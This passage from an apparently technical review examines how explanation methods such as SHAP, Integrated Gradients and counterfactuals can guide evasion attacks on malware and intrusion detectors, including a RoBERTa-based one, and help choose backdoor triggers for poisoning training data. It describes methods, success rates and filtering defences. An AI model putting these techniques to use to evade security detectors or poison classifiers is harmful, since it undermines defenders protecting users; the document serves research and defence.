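| Section | Lowest SHAP | First block | Highest SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
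| .text (code) | 17.7% | 27.5% | 57.4% |
| .data | 10.2% | 31.3% | 35.9% |
| .rdata | 12.2% | 38.8% | 49.0% |
| .rsrc | 18.8% | 23.1% | 38.0% |

The highest-ranked block beats the lowest-ranked one by 19 to 40 percentage points, but no attacker would choose the lowest-ranked block. Always choosing the first block is a fairer baseline because it takes no knowledge of the model, and the highest-ranked block beats it by 5 to 30 points. The abstract claims an improvement over random locations, but the results don't include a random baseline.

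Success depended on the size of a region's attributions, not on whether they were positive or negative. Aryal and colleagues suggest that gradient descent can exploit an influential region whether it currently raises or lowers the score. Another reason is that their baseline for each file was 100 other malicious files. SHAP values that measure malware against malware average about zero over a large set, so the sign of the average carries little information.

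An explanation of one file was also a poor guide to other files. In one example the resources section, .rsrc, counted towards a malicious verdict, but on average across all 500 files it counted slightly against one. Aryal and colleagues conclude that each file needs its own explanation. The TTL ranking in network traffic did carry over to new flows, presumably because the fourth packet's TTL always occupies the same place in the vector, while the sections of a program vary in size and position. Someone who steals an incident report might therefore gain more from an explained flow, which could help him disguise many others, than from an explained program, which may be useful only for that program.

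Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, attacked a newer kind of detector. A control-flow graph maps the order in which the parts of a program can run. Their detector turns the graph into a list of 16 function names and gives the list to RoBERTa, a language model, which classifies it like a piece of text. The researchers computed attributions with Integrated Gradients:

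$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the input, $x'$ is a reference input, and $f$ is the model's score. The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input. The attack replaces every function name that has a positive attribution with a meaningless invented name, and repeats this for up to five rounds.

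On average, the attack succeeded on 88 to 91 per cent of malicious samples, depending on the number of rounds, against a model built from 9,579 files. It succeeded on 62 to 70 per cent against a model built from about 148,000 files. The paper's conclusion gives 94 per cent for the larger dataset, which matches none of the reported averages. Between 24 and 31 per cent of the samples in the larger dataset had no function with a positive attribution, so the attack had nothing to change.

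Wheeler and colleagues think that positive and negative parts of the function names cancelled out in those samples. The reference input is another possible cause. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the input's score minus the reference's score, so a malicious file can have no positive attributions if the reference scores at least as high as the file.

Wheeler and colleagues altered lists of names but didn't build any programs. They argue that a programmer with the source code could get a similar graph by moving internal functions into a separate library. That seems harder to do for the most common names in their smaller dataset, which include the program's entry point and functions supplied by Windows. They also didn't test replacing randomly chosen names. A model given only 16 names might well change its classification when several are nonsense, whichever ones the attacker picks.

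*xPriMES* (2026) describes an attack that produces working programs and needs only verdicts from the target. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which changes to make. A surrogate model gives a continuous score for each attempt, and the real detector gives its label. SHAP helps select which past attempts the software learns from again. The system evaded detectors up to 97.4 per cent of the time and outperformed another system, PSP-Mal. But the two systems differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate SHAP's contribution.

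### An attack with working traffic

Okada, Jmila and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Driven Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detectors*, checked that their altered attacks still worked. They set up an attacking machine and a victim server, and carried out password guessing and cross-site scripting, which plants a script in a web page. For the detectors, they trained neural networks on two public datasets and then fine-tuned them on traffic from their own laboratory.

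They also used the explainer differently, applying it to the attacks the detector missed instead of the ones it caught. They ran KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's inputs and output scores, to find the features that mattered most in those attacks. They then plotted missed and detected attacks against three of these features to see which way to change them. They preferred features with weak links to the others, to limit side effects, and a person made the final choice. On one of the datasets, several top-ranked features described things like the connection's state or protocol, which the researchers couldn't easily alter or had ruled out changing, so they went further down the list.

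The evasion rate was 95.7 per cent in one of the four combinations of attack and dataset and 100 per cent in the other three. The altered attacks still succeeded against the victim. An earlier version of the method used Integrated Gradients, which required access to the detector's internals, and reached the same rates in the two combinations it covered.

These results demonstrate a working attack more convincingly than the ones on vectors, but they reveal less about explanations because Okada and colleagues compared their method only with its own earlier version. Anyone with both sets of flows could plot missed attacks against detected ones without SHAP, and nobody checked whether the plots alone would have led to the same features. KernelSHAP also needs numerical scores, and an attacker who has those can change a feature and see directly how the score changes.

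### Comparison with an ordinary optimizer

Beating random changes shows that attributions contain some information about the detector. It doesn't show that an attacker needs them, because he could use one of the standard optimizers for finding adversarial examples. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every feature a small distance in whichever direction increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps:

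$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\bigr)$$

$L$ is the model's error, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back within the allowed range. The attacker can use the toy detector's gradient to find exactly how much each change would lower the logit. With the SHAP values, he can find the right direction for each change, but the amounts are wrong.

Running DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients requires access to the network's internals, and anyone with that access can also compute the gradient. El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested two optimizers, FGSM and PGD, on neural network intrusion detectors without guidance from explanations. With features scaled from 0 to 1 and each change limited to 0.1, FGSM succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time and PGD 74.6 per cent. After the researchers corrected the altered vectors to obey protocol rules, the rates fell to 51.5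 and 58.8 per cent. An optimizer that respected the rules at every step might do better. The models and limits differ too much to compare these rates with Mangiacapre and colleagues' 94 per cent, but more than half of these attacks succeeded without attributions.

In *A DeepSHAP-based Adversarial Attack on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Chung and Han (2026) restricted PGD to the features that DeepSHAP ranked highest and compared this attack with FGSM and ordinary PGD. Most of the other studies lack such a comparison. They call theattack's success rate "competitive", so the explanation doesn't seem to have made evasion more likely, but the attack changed far fewer features. The altered inputs were also less unusual as measured by an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its training data and reproduces unfamiliar inputs badly.

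Sparser changes could help an attacker, who has to reproduce every changed feature in actual traffic. But Mangiacapre and colleagues object that gradient-based changes like these often produce unrealistic traffic. An attacker could also get a short list of features without SHAP, by keeping only those with the largest gradients. EG-Booster, an earlier method by Amich and Eshete, also combined an ordinary attack with explanations, using the explanations to drop proposed changes that were unlikely to matter and to add others.

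| Study | Who computed the explanation | What they altered | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues | Researchers with full access | Program files, some of which broke | Lowest-ranked and first blocks |
| Okada and colleagues | Researchers with access to scores | Working traffic | Their own earlier method |
| Mangiacapre and colleagues | Researchers with full access | Vectors | Random changes |
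| Chung and Han | Researchers with full access | Vectors | FGSM and PGD |
| *xPriMES* | The attacker, probably from a surrogate | Working programs | Another complete system |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Researchers with full access | Lists of function names | None |

No detector in these studies released its attributions to an attacker who otherwise saw only labels. The attackers already had gradients, scores or a surrogate to search with, so attributions would probably help them only a little, by somewhat reducing the number of attempts or the number of features to change. None of the studies tests whether attributions would reduce a label-only attacker's submissions by as large a share on a real detector as on the toy one. A real detector has thousands of interacting features and a baseline the attacker may not know.

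## Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation of a malicious verdict describes a similar file that the detector would have classified as benign. Researchers compute counterfactuals and adversarial examples by solving the same kind of optimisation problem, but many of the counterfactuals a vendor might offer would not help an attacker evade the detector, because the file they describe is no longer malware.

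### One formula for both

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, write both problems as

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the altered input, $f$ is the classifier, $y'$ is the desired verdict, and $d$ measures the distance between the two inputs. A person seeking an explanation and an attacker trying to fool the classifier both look for the smallest change to $x$ that produces $y'$.

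Wachter and colleagues solve a softer version, in which a weight $\lambda$ penalises missing the target:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x,x')$$

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" describes a search that raises $\lambda$, the weight on reaching the target output $y'$, until the model's output is close enough to $y'$. The paper acknowledges the overlap with attacks and calls the output of DeepFool, a well-known method for finding adversarial examples, "a counterfactual by a different name". It presents this overlap as an advantage, because existing fast attack methods could compute explanations.

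They did think that attackers usually chose the wrong distance. Attacks on images tend to change many pixels slightly, while a person can only take in an explanation that changes a few things. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. This favours solutions that change few features. (It needs adjusting for malware, because a yes/no feature that fewer than half of all files have has a median absolute deviation of zero.)

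The toy detector from earlier sections has the logit $2.0A + 1.5B - 1.0C + 0.5D - 1.5$, and the malicious sample (1,1,0,1) scores 2.5. Suppose for a moment that its features could take any value. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the nearest point on the decision boundary is

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = (0.33,\ 0.5,\ 0.33,\ 0.83)$$

where $f(x)$ is the logit and $w$ the list of weights. DeepFool goes straight to this point, and Wachter and colleagues' method approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. But nobody can build a file that contains a third of an encryption routine. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with data on law students, where their search assigned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 to a race variable that could only be 0 or 1. They fixed it by trying each permitted value separately and keeping the closest solution.

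If the toy features can only be 0 or 1, the detector classifies seven variants of the sample as benign:

| Variant | Features changed | Logit | Keeps A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,1) | A, B | −1.0 | no |
| (0,1,1,1) | A, C | −0.5 | no |
| (0,0,0,0) | A, B, D | −1.5 | no |
| (0,0,1,1) | A, B, C | −2.0 | no |
| (0,1,1,0) | A, C, D | −1.0 | no |
| (1,0,1,0) | B, C, D | −0.5 | yes |
| (0,0,1,0) | A, B, C, D | −2.5 | no |

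The two nearest variants are the counterfactuals, and both remove A, the harmful part. The only variant that would help an attacker needs three changes.

### How close the solutions are in practice

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when explanation methods and attack methods return the same point. They approximated the classifier by a linear function near the input and solved each method's problem exactly. They write Wachter and colleagues' objective with $\lambda$ multiplying the distance instead of the error, so a smaller $\lambda$ now puts more emphasis on reaching the target. With a target logit of 0, their solutions imply that the counterfactual and DeepFool's adversarial example are this far apart:

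$$\lVert x_{CF} - x_{DF} \rVert = \frac{\lambda\,|f(x)|}{\lVert w \rVert\,(\lambda + \lVert w \rVert^2)}$$

The gap disappears as $\lambda$ goes to 0, and for any fixed $\lambda$ it is smaller for inputs near the boundary. The paper gives a different condition for exact equality, $\lambda = \lVert w \rVert^2/(\lVert w \rVert^2 - 1)$, but this seems to be an algebra mistake. On the toy detector, that value of $\lambda$ leaves the logit at 0.33, which still counts as malicious. The mistake doesn't undermine the equivalence, because Wachter and colleagues' procedure moves towards the limit where the gap disappears. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a similar result for a third method, an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

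The paper also proves upper bounds on the distances between solutions, and none of its experiments violated them. Staying within the bounds is weak evidence that the solutions are similar, because the bounds can be very loose. For the toy sample with $\lambda = 1$, the counterfactual and DeepFool's solution are 0.11 apart, while the bound is about 5.9, even though two vectors of four yes/no features can be at most 2 apart.

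Pawelczyk and colleagues directly compared counterfactual explanation methods with adversarial attacks, using logistic regression and neural network classifiers on data about income, bail decisions and credit applications. Some of the methods and attacks follow the classifier's gradient, while others search with a generative model that has learned what real data looks like, so that the altered input is realistic. For each person, they ranked the features by how much each method or attack changed them, then compared the rankings. On the income and bail data, average correlations between an explanation method and an attack of the same type ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. When the types differed, the correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.86.

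None of this data concerned security, and the experiments let the explanation methods change every feature, including ones a real applicant couldn't change. Pawelczyk and colleagues also counted any input that changed the classifier's output as a successful attack, without checking whether the new output was wrong, a check that matters a great deal for malware. Their results show that attackers and explainers can run almost the same search, but not that every result is useful to an attacker.

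### Meaning and misclassification

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. The first was the choice of distance measure. The second was that an adversarial image lies slightly outside the space of real images, so it isn't a "possible world" in the way that a person having a higher salary is.

Browne and Swift reject both. They point to attacks that change a single pixel, which are sparse and visible but explain nothing. Other adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed, so such images are possible. In their view, the difference lies in the semantics of the input, meaning how its features relate to human concepts. A person understands what it means to have a higher income. Changing the redness of one pixel may change the classification just as effectively, but it doesn't help the person understand why the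 image was classified as a "building".

An analyst can make sense of a counterfactual explanation that removes an app's permission to send text messages, but would learn very little from one that changes byte 40,213 of a program. An attacker can use the second without understanding it, as long as the change evades the detector and the program still runs. A security vendor therefore can't assume that an explanation is safe because it is hard to read.

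Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ by definition and that semantics can't distinguish them. He cites researchers who have built adversarial examples from meaningful data such as loan applications, and others who have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. His main argument that the two differ is that a classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, since a picture of a 3 can be changed into a picture of a 9, but would have no adversarial examples, because nothing fools it.

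In his definitions, a counterfactual is an input with a different verdict that is as close as possible to the original. An adversarial example only has to lie within some chosen distance $\varepsilon$, but the classifier must get it wrong:

$$d(x,x') < \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad f(x') \neq y_{true}(x')$$

Freiesleben regards misclassification as the main difference between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and closeness as a lesser one. Closeness matters for an explanation because an unnecessary change looks like a cause. If a counterfactual for a loan application raised the applicant's salary and also changed her gender, she might conclude that gender affected the decision when it didn't. An attacker can tolerate unnecessary changes, and may prefer an input well past the decision boundary because it is more likely to fool other models.

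If distance is the number of changes, the toy sample's counterfactuals and adversarial examples don't overlap under these definitions. The two nearest variants are harmless files that the detector correctly passes. The variant (1,0,1,0) is misclassified, but it is farther away.

Freiesleben's account fits evasion better than Browne and Swift's, because an attacker gains nothing from a correct benign verdict. It also works better for malware than for loans, because whether a program is harmful usually doesn't depend on the detector's output. Ransomware, for example, is harmful even if the detector labels it benign. Browne and Swift observe that there is no such independent truth against which to check a bank model's credit decisions. Some cases remain unclear, such as remote-control tools that both IT departments and intruders use.

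### When a counterfactual is an evasion

The case against releasing counterfactuals rests on three premises:

1. A counterfactual for a malicious verdict is a variant that the detector classifies as benign.
2. The attacker can build that variant as a real file or network flow.
3. The variant still does harm.

If all three are true, the explanation gives the attacker an evasion.

A correct counterfactual changes the verdict by definition, but explanation software doesn't always find one. In *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025) compared several methods on neural networks trained with three public datasets of network traffic, explaining 1,000 attack flows from each. An implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method essentially never changed the verdict. DiCE, which returns several different counterfactuals,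 found at least one for 99 per cent of flows in one dataset, 4 per cent in another and 100 per cent in the third. These failures may come from the methods' settings, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues' gradient attacks, which search in much the same way as Wachter and colleagues' method, often succeeded against similar detectors.

Whether anyone can build the variant is more doubtful. Galwaduge and Samarabandu give five counterfactuals for one attack flow. The original flow has two packets and lasts three microseconds, a rate of about 667,000 packets per second. All five counterfactuals have one packet and last one microsecond, a rate of one million packets per second, but their listed rate is 0.04. Two of them also carry 77,926 bytes in total, although their longest packet is 0 bytes. No machine could produce such a flow. An attacker might get a useful hint from the values but couldn't simply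 copy them.

The toy detector satisfies the first premise, and perhaps the second, but its nearest counterfactuals fail the third because they remove A, the harmful part. They do so only because the detector learned to give A a large weight. If A's weight were 0.5 instead of 2.0, the sample's logit would be 1.0, and removing B, which would lower it to −0.5, would be the only single change that changed the classification. The nearest counterfactual would then keep A, so the explanation would be an evasion. Like attributions, counterfactuals are most dangerous when a detector relies on incidental features, which is also when its engineers most need them.

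Real detectors may be worse than the toy one in this respect. Freiesleben explains that the shared formula usually produces misclassified images because, with thousands of pixels, the training data covers only a tiny part of the possible inputs, and the nearest input with a different verdict probably lies far from that data. A malware detector that uses thousands of features, or raw bytes, has the same weakness, so its nearest counterfactual might well still be harmful. But inputs far from the training data are also the least likely to correspond to working files, so the second premise becomes less likely as the third becomes more likely.

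The changes to the flow that Galwaduge and Samarabandu print also seem to have made it harmless. The original comes from a dataset of denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with traffic. If the printed values are read literally, the altered flow sends an empty packet about every 24 seconds, which would add almost nothing to a flood.

A harmless counterfactual can still help an attacker by suggesting a useful change, such as adding C to the toy sample, or by helping him copy the detector. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2021) focus on such threats in *Adversarial XAI Methods in Cybersecurity*. They propose an attack that uses counterfactual explanations to compromise the confidentiality and privacy of security classifiers without access to the model's internals, and they discuss how explanations could assist evasion, poisoning and backdoors. Copying a model requires only that the counterfactual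 actually changes the verdict, so the attack can succeed even if the altered file would be impossible to build or would do no damage.

### Actionability

A refused loan applicant can't use a counterfactual that makes her ten years younger. Designers of explanations therefore add actionability constraints, which restrict the changes to ones the recipient could make. In the simplest case, the search holds certain features fixed:

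$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \ \text{ and } \ x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for every fixed feature } i$$

A malware author also has a feature he cannot change, in this case A. If he can make the toy service hold A fixed, the nearest counterfactual becomes (1,0,1,0), and his next submission passes. With an unrestricted counterfactual, he would need 2.5 submissions on average. The constraint that makes the explanation useful to an honest applicant therefore also gives the malware author a working evasion.

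The distance function can have the same effect even if the service doesn't explicitly offer this option. If changing A counts as more than two ordinary changes, then changing B, C and D gives a smaller distance than changing A and one other feature. A vendor might give A this much weight with good intentions, reasoning that developers find it hard to remove a central function of their program.

Other improvements also help the attacker. Plausibility constraints keep the altered input close to real data, so he is more likely to be able to build it. Showing several different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues recommend to help honest applicants, gives him more chances to find one that preserves the harm. If the toy service returned all seven benign variants, the list would include the one he needs.

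Generative methods for explaining and attacking a classifier can be very similar. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and NAE, an attack, both search for realistic inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the two methods have equivalent objectives if they use the same generative model and C-CHVAE doesn't hold any features fixed. In this comparison, C-CHVAE differs from the attack in being able to hold features fixed, which would also be useful to a malware author.

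An attacker can also act on a counterfactual more easily than a loan applicant can. Freiesleben notes that by the time an applicant has earned a higher salary, she will be older and the bank may use a different model. A malware author can edit his program the same day. A higher salary may also make the applicant more likely to repay, whereas an attacker who removes B and keeps A changes the classifier's output without making the program less malicious. This resembles another of Freiesleben's examples, in which the applicant gets the loan by claiming to own two more pets than she has, which changes the model's output but not her finances.

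### From alerts to blocking rules

Defenders can also use counterfactuals. A counterfactual that shows how an attack flow would have to change to look benign also shows what distinguishes the attack from benign traffic. Galwaduge and Samarabandu aim to turn this information into rules that block further attacks, faster than an analyst could from a list of important features.

The researchers generate the counterfactuals with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that learns to remove noise from data. The software adds noise to the attack flow and then removes it in many small steps. At each step, it also uses the classifier's gradient to push the flow towards a benign classification, while a penalty on distance keeps it near the original. A full run takes 2,500 steps, so they then trained a faster version that needs 250.

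| Dataset | Flows | Features | Changed on average | Verdict changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 257,499 | 34 | 17.9 | 100% | 0.92 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 190,383 | 32 | 16.3 | 99% | 1.65 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 2,756,124 | 49 | 30.7 | 100% | 0.54 |

These results are for the faster version. "Verdict changed" gives the share of attack flows for which that version found at least one benign variant. It succeeded almost every time but changed more than half of the features in each dataset. DiCE changed fewer than four features on CIC-IDS-2017 with the same success rate. A counterfactual that changes half of a flow's features is hard for an analyst to read and probably isn't the nearest one. It also gives an attacker more changes to reproduce, so a method that produces such counterfactuals may be somewhat safer to release.

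To make the rules, Galwaduge and Samarabandu left one type of attack out of the training data to stand in for a new threat, then did the same with a second type on another dataset. They generated counterfactuals for each unseen attack and trained a decision tree to separate the attack flows from the counterfactuals. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as a limit on the variation in packet timing combined with certain protocols. For comparison, they also trained trees on attack flows and real benign traffic. The comparison tree for a flood that abuses the directory service LDAP gave a single rule based on packet timing and length, which could apply to many kinds of flood. The counterfactual rules used more specific features, such as the protocol and TCP flags.

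According to the paper's abstract, the rules can filter out attacks effectively, but the researchers write in the discussion that they didn't evaluate filtering. They don't report how many attacks or how much legitimate traffic the rules would block. More specific rules may miss more attacks. A tree trained on generated flows may also learn to distinguish real traffic from the generator's mistakes, and a rule that separates real attack flows from impossible ones could block a lot of ordinary traffic.

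A blocking rule also depends on a detector that recognises the attack. On one of the two unseen attacks, the classifier was 81.8 per cent accurate. Flows it misses produce no alert, so there is no counterfactual explanation for them. For flows it catches, the defender has an advantage over the attacker because he can use a counterfactual without being able to build the flow it describes. He only needs to know which values to look for.

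### The honest developer

Suppose an installer has features B and D but not A. The toy detector gives it a logit of 0.5 and wrongly blocks it. Its two nearest counterfactuals each differ from it by one feature. Removing B lowers the logit to −1.0, and adding C lowers it to −0.5. The developer could make either change in the next version.

Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a different one in future. The counterfactuals help this developer do all three. He learns what triggered the verdict, can show the vendor that B is harmless in his program, and knows how to avoid being blocked again. Wachter and colleagues also present counterfactuals as a modest form of disclosure, because counterfactuals give only the minimum information needed to change a decision, but in security that minimum may be all an attacker needs.

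An attacker can get the same explanation as the honest developer by submitting a harmless decoy that resembles the installer. He learns to remove B and add C, and makes both changes to his malware. The result, (1,0,1,1), has a logit of 0, so the detector still blocks it. If he then removes D, the malware passes. He has used three submissions, including the decoy, which is only one fewer than the average with labels alone. With a detector that has thousands of features, the explanation could save him many more submissions or none, depending on whether changes that work for the decoy also work for the malware.

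A developer whose program resembles malware in its central function is harder to help. A tool that encrypts its owner's documents for safekeeping might have the same vector as the malicious sample, (1,1,0,1). Its developer must keep A, so he needs the same counterfactual as the malware author, (1,0,1,0). The benign verdict would be correct for his tool but a successful evasion for the malware. The vendor can't tell the two requests apart from the vectors, and requiring every counterfactual to remove A would make the explanation useless to the developer.

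The vendor could instead verify who is asking, or have a person examine the program and correct the verdict. A review would solve the developer's immediate problem without giving him a counterfactual, but it wouldn't tell him how to keep his next version from being blocked.

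## Feature attributions as a guide to poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who evades a trained detector often has to repeat the work for each malicious file. If he can tamper with the training data, he may get one pattern that hides many files. He picks a trigger, adds it to harmless programs and gets those programs into the vendor's training set, so that the classifier learns to treat the trigger as a sign of benign software. Later he adds it to his malware. Severi and colleagues showed that SHAP values can help him choose the trigger.

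### Why clean labels make the trigger important

Vendors must retrain their detectors as malware changes, and they need examples of a huge range of legitimate software, including custom programs, old versions and the output of different compilers. Threat feeds supply these examples, and a harmless file from a stranger looks like any other contribution. Proper screening would take specialists, and there are too many files for them to check.

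Antivirus engines label the files, so an attacker can't submit malware with a benign label. If he could, the trigger would be the main difference between his files and other malware, and the classifier would have to learn it to get those labels right. Instead, his files have to be harmless to be labeled benign. They already have plenty of benign features, so the classifier can label them correctly without learning the trigger. He therefore needs a trigger that strongly affects the classifier.

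An attacker gains more influence by choosing a rare feature value. Suppose the training set has 600,000 files and the attacker adds 6,000 benign ones that all share one value of some feature. If 100,000 of the original files have that value and half of them are malicious, the benign share among files with the value rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If ten of the original files have it and all ten are malicious, the benign share rises from zero to 99.8 per cent. However, 6,000 files that share a rare value are also easier to find.

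### Choosing features and values with SHAP

The attacker has to choose the trigger's features and then a value for each one. Severi and colleagues rank features by summing either their SHAP values or the absolute values of these over the training files. A large negative plain sum marks a feature that, overall, pushes the classifier towards benign. The absolute sum measures how influential a feature is, whatever its direction. If a feature has attributions of +2, +2, −2 and −2 in four files, its plain sum is 0 because the effects cancel, but its absolute sum is 8.

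They then choose among values that already occur in benign training files. A rule called MinPopulation takes the rarest value and doesn't use SHAP. CountSHAP looks for common values that push the score towards benign. CountAbsSHAP looks for values that are common but have little effect on the score in either direction:

$$\arg\min_v \left[\frac{\alpha}{c_v} + \beta \sum_{x_v \in X} |S_{x_v}|\right]$$

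Here $c_v$ is the number of files with value $v$, the sum is the total size of that value's attributions in those files, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. CountSHAP uses the same formula without the absolute value signs.

Severi and colleagues present CountAbsSHAP as a compromise between rare and common values, but the formula seems to favour rare ones. It adds up the sizes of a value's attributions across every file with that value, so the sum grows as the value becomes more common. If the attributions average 0.01 in size and both weights are 1, the formula is lowest for a value that occurs in only ten files. It can select a common value only if that value's attributions are almost zero.

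The *Independent* strategy picks the most influential features and then chooses a value for each one separately, using MinPopulation or CountAbsSHAP. The *Combined* strategy picks the feature that leans most towards benign, gives it a common benign-leaning value, discards every file without that value, and repeats these steps with the remaining files.

Suppose 60 benign programs come from compiler P and have five sections each, while 40 come from compiler Q and have eight. The Independent strategy might pair compiler P with eight sections, a combination that no program in the data has. If the Combined strategy chooses compiler P first, it discards the other 40 programs and can then only choose five sections. Its trigger therefore always appears in real files. In the experiments on Windows programs, Independent triggers matched no existing file after three or four features, while Combined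 triggers of up to 32 features still matched hundreds or thousands.

### Attacks on Windows malware detectors

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on the EMBER dataset, which has 2,351 features and 600,000 labelled training files. They used two detectors, LightGBM, a set of decision trees each trained to correct the errors of earlier ones, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network. They added the trigger to malware that the clean detector recognised and measured how much of it the poisoned detector still caught, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

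With 6,000 poisoned files, or 1 per cent of the training set, an eight-feature trigger chosen by the Independent strategy with CountAbsSHAP cut LightGBM's accuracy on this malware to 2.8 per cent. Accuracy fell to 14.9 per cent with MinPopulation and 23.7 per cent with the Combined strategy. With only 1,500 poisoned files, CountAbsSHAP still cut it to about 31 per cent. The vendor would have had little reason to suspect an attack, because accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

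The neural network was harder to poison and needed larger triggers. With 1 per cent poisoning, the Combined strategy reduced its accuracy to 11 per cent using 16 features and 5 per cent using 32. More poison sometimes made the Independent strategy less effective. With 16 features and CountAbsSHAP, the network's accuracy was 21 per cent with 3,000 poisoned files but 54 per cent with 12,000. Severi and colleagues observe that trigger size mattered more than the amount of poison for this network, but they don't explain why adding poison sometimes weakened the attack.

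An attacker modifying a real program can't set most of these features. The vast majority come from hashing, which condenses data such as the strings in a file into a fixed set of numbers that are very hard to control. The attacker could edit only 35 features directly, and the researchers reduced these to 17 by removing those that depend on others. The table shows how these limits weakened the attack on LightGBM, again with 1 per cent poisoning.

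| How the attacker computed SHAP values | Features in the trigger | Accuracy on triggered malware |
|---|---|---|
| On the real detector, with full access | 8 | 2.8% |
| On the real detector, with full access | 16 | 0.02% |
| On a surrogate | 16 | about 18% |
| On the real detector, through queries only | 17 editable | 44.6% |
| On a surrogate | 17 editable | 54.5% |
| On a surrogate, with a fifth of the training data | 17 editable | about 89% |

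The last attacker used the Combined strategy and reduced accuracy much further by submitting more files. At 4 per cent poisoning, accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. Using a surrogate and the 17 editable features also worked against the neural network, reducing its accuracy to 56.8 per cent.

Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Severi and colleagues say that the query-only attacker, who reached 44.6 per cent, was slightly weaker than one with full access. But in their defence experiments they report 55.8 per cent for an attacker with full access, the same 17 features and the same strategy, so the results can't show how much an attacker gains from having the real model's internals instead of queries or a surrogate.

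To test whether altered programs still worked, the researchers tried to add triggers to 100 benign and 100 malicious files for each detector, then ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records a program's behaviour. When they couldn't add a trigger, it was usually because the file was already larger than the size the trigger called for. All the altered benign files still counted as benign. Of the malicious files that received the trigger, 61 to 66 per cent still behaved maliciously, or 47 of the original 100 for one detector and 44 for the other. The trigger wasn't responsible for every loss, since seven of the 100 malicious files had shown nothing malicious even before alteration. An attacker who writes his own malware could also design it around the trigger.

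### PDF files and Android apps

Severi and colleagues also attacked a PDF detector trained on 10,000 files, half of them malicious. The detector was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. With 1.5 per cent poisoning, a 30-feature Combined trigger reduced its accuracy on triggered malware to 21.1 per cent. Results varied widely at lower poisoning rates, perhaps because the dataset was small and bugs in the editing tool further limited which files could carry the trigger.

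The Android detector was a linear classifier with more than 545,000 features, trained on the Drebin dataset of about 129,000 apps. To keep the apps working, the attack only added entries to the list of permissions and hardware that each app requests. The researchers trained a LightGBM surrogate on 991 selected features and computed its SHAP values. At a 2 per cent poisoning rate, the resulting 30-feature trigger cut the linear detector's accuracy to 42.9 per cent, even though the surrogate was built from decision trees.

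### Filtering the training data

A vendor can try to remove the poison before training. Severi and colleagues tested three filters on the 32 most important features, assuming the vendor knew that attackers would target such features. Isolation Forest flags files that random splits of the data separate quickly from the rest. HDBSCAN, a clustering method, flags suspiciously dense groups. Spectral signatures score each file by how far it lies along the direction in which the benign files vary most. Each attack used the 17 editable features and 6,000 poisoned files, and the table shows how many of those files each filter removed.

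| Detector | Trigger | Isolation Forest | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Independent, MinPopulation | 6,000 | 3,825 | 962 |
| LightGBM | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 6,000 | 3,372 | 961 |
| LightGBM | Combined | 204 | 1,607 | 328 |
| EmberNN | Independent, MinPopulation | 6,000 | 3,075 | 906 |
| EmberNN | Independent, CountAbsSHAP | 6,000 | 2,499 | 906 |
| EmberNN | Combined | 175 | 1,610 | 904 |

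Isolation Forest removed every Independent poison and restored accuracy on triggered malware to above 99 per cent. It also removed between 11,000 and 15,400 of about 300,000 genuine benign files. It worked only after the features were reduced to 32, and on the full set it found about 1 per cent of the poison.

Against the Combined strategy, the filters did no better than deleting benign files at random. Isolation Forest removed 3.4 per cent of the poison from LightGBM's training data and 3 per cent of the genuine files. HDBSCAN removed 27 per cent of the poison and about 38 per cent of the genuine files, so the proportion of poison in the remaining data rose.

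This disguise weakens the attack. With only 17 editable features, the Combined trigger left accuracy at 83.2 per cent for LightGBM and 84.6 per cent for EmberNN, so the classifiers still caught most of the triggered malware. The attacker could choose between a strong trigger that one filter removed completely and a weak trigger that the filters missed. Later work has found triggers that are both strong and hard to detect.

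### How much SHAP contributes

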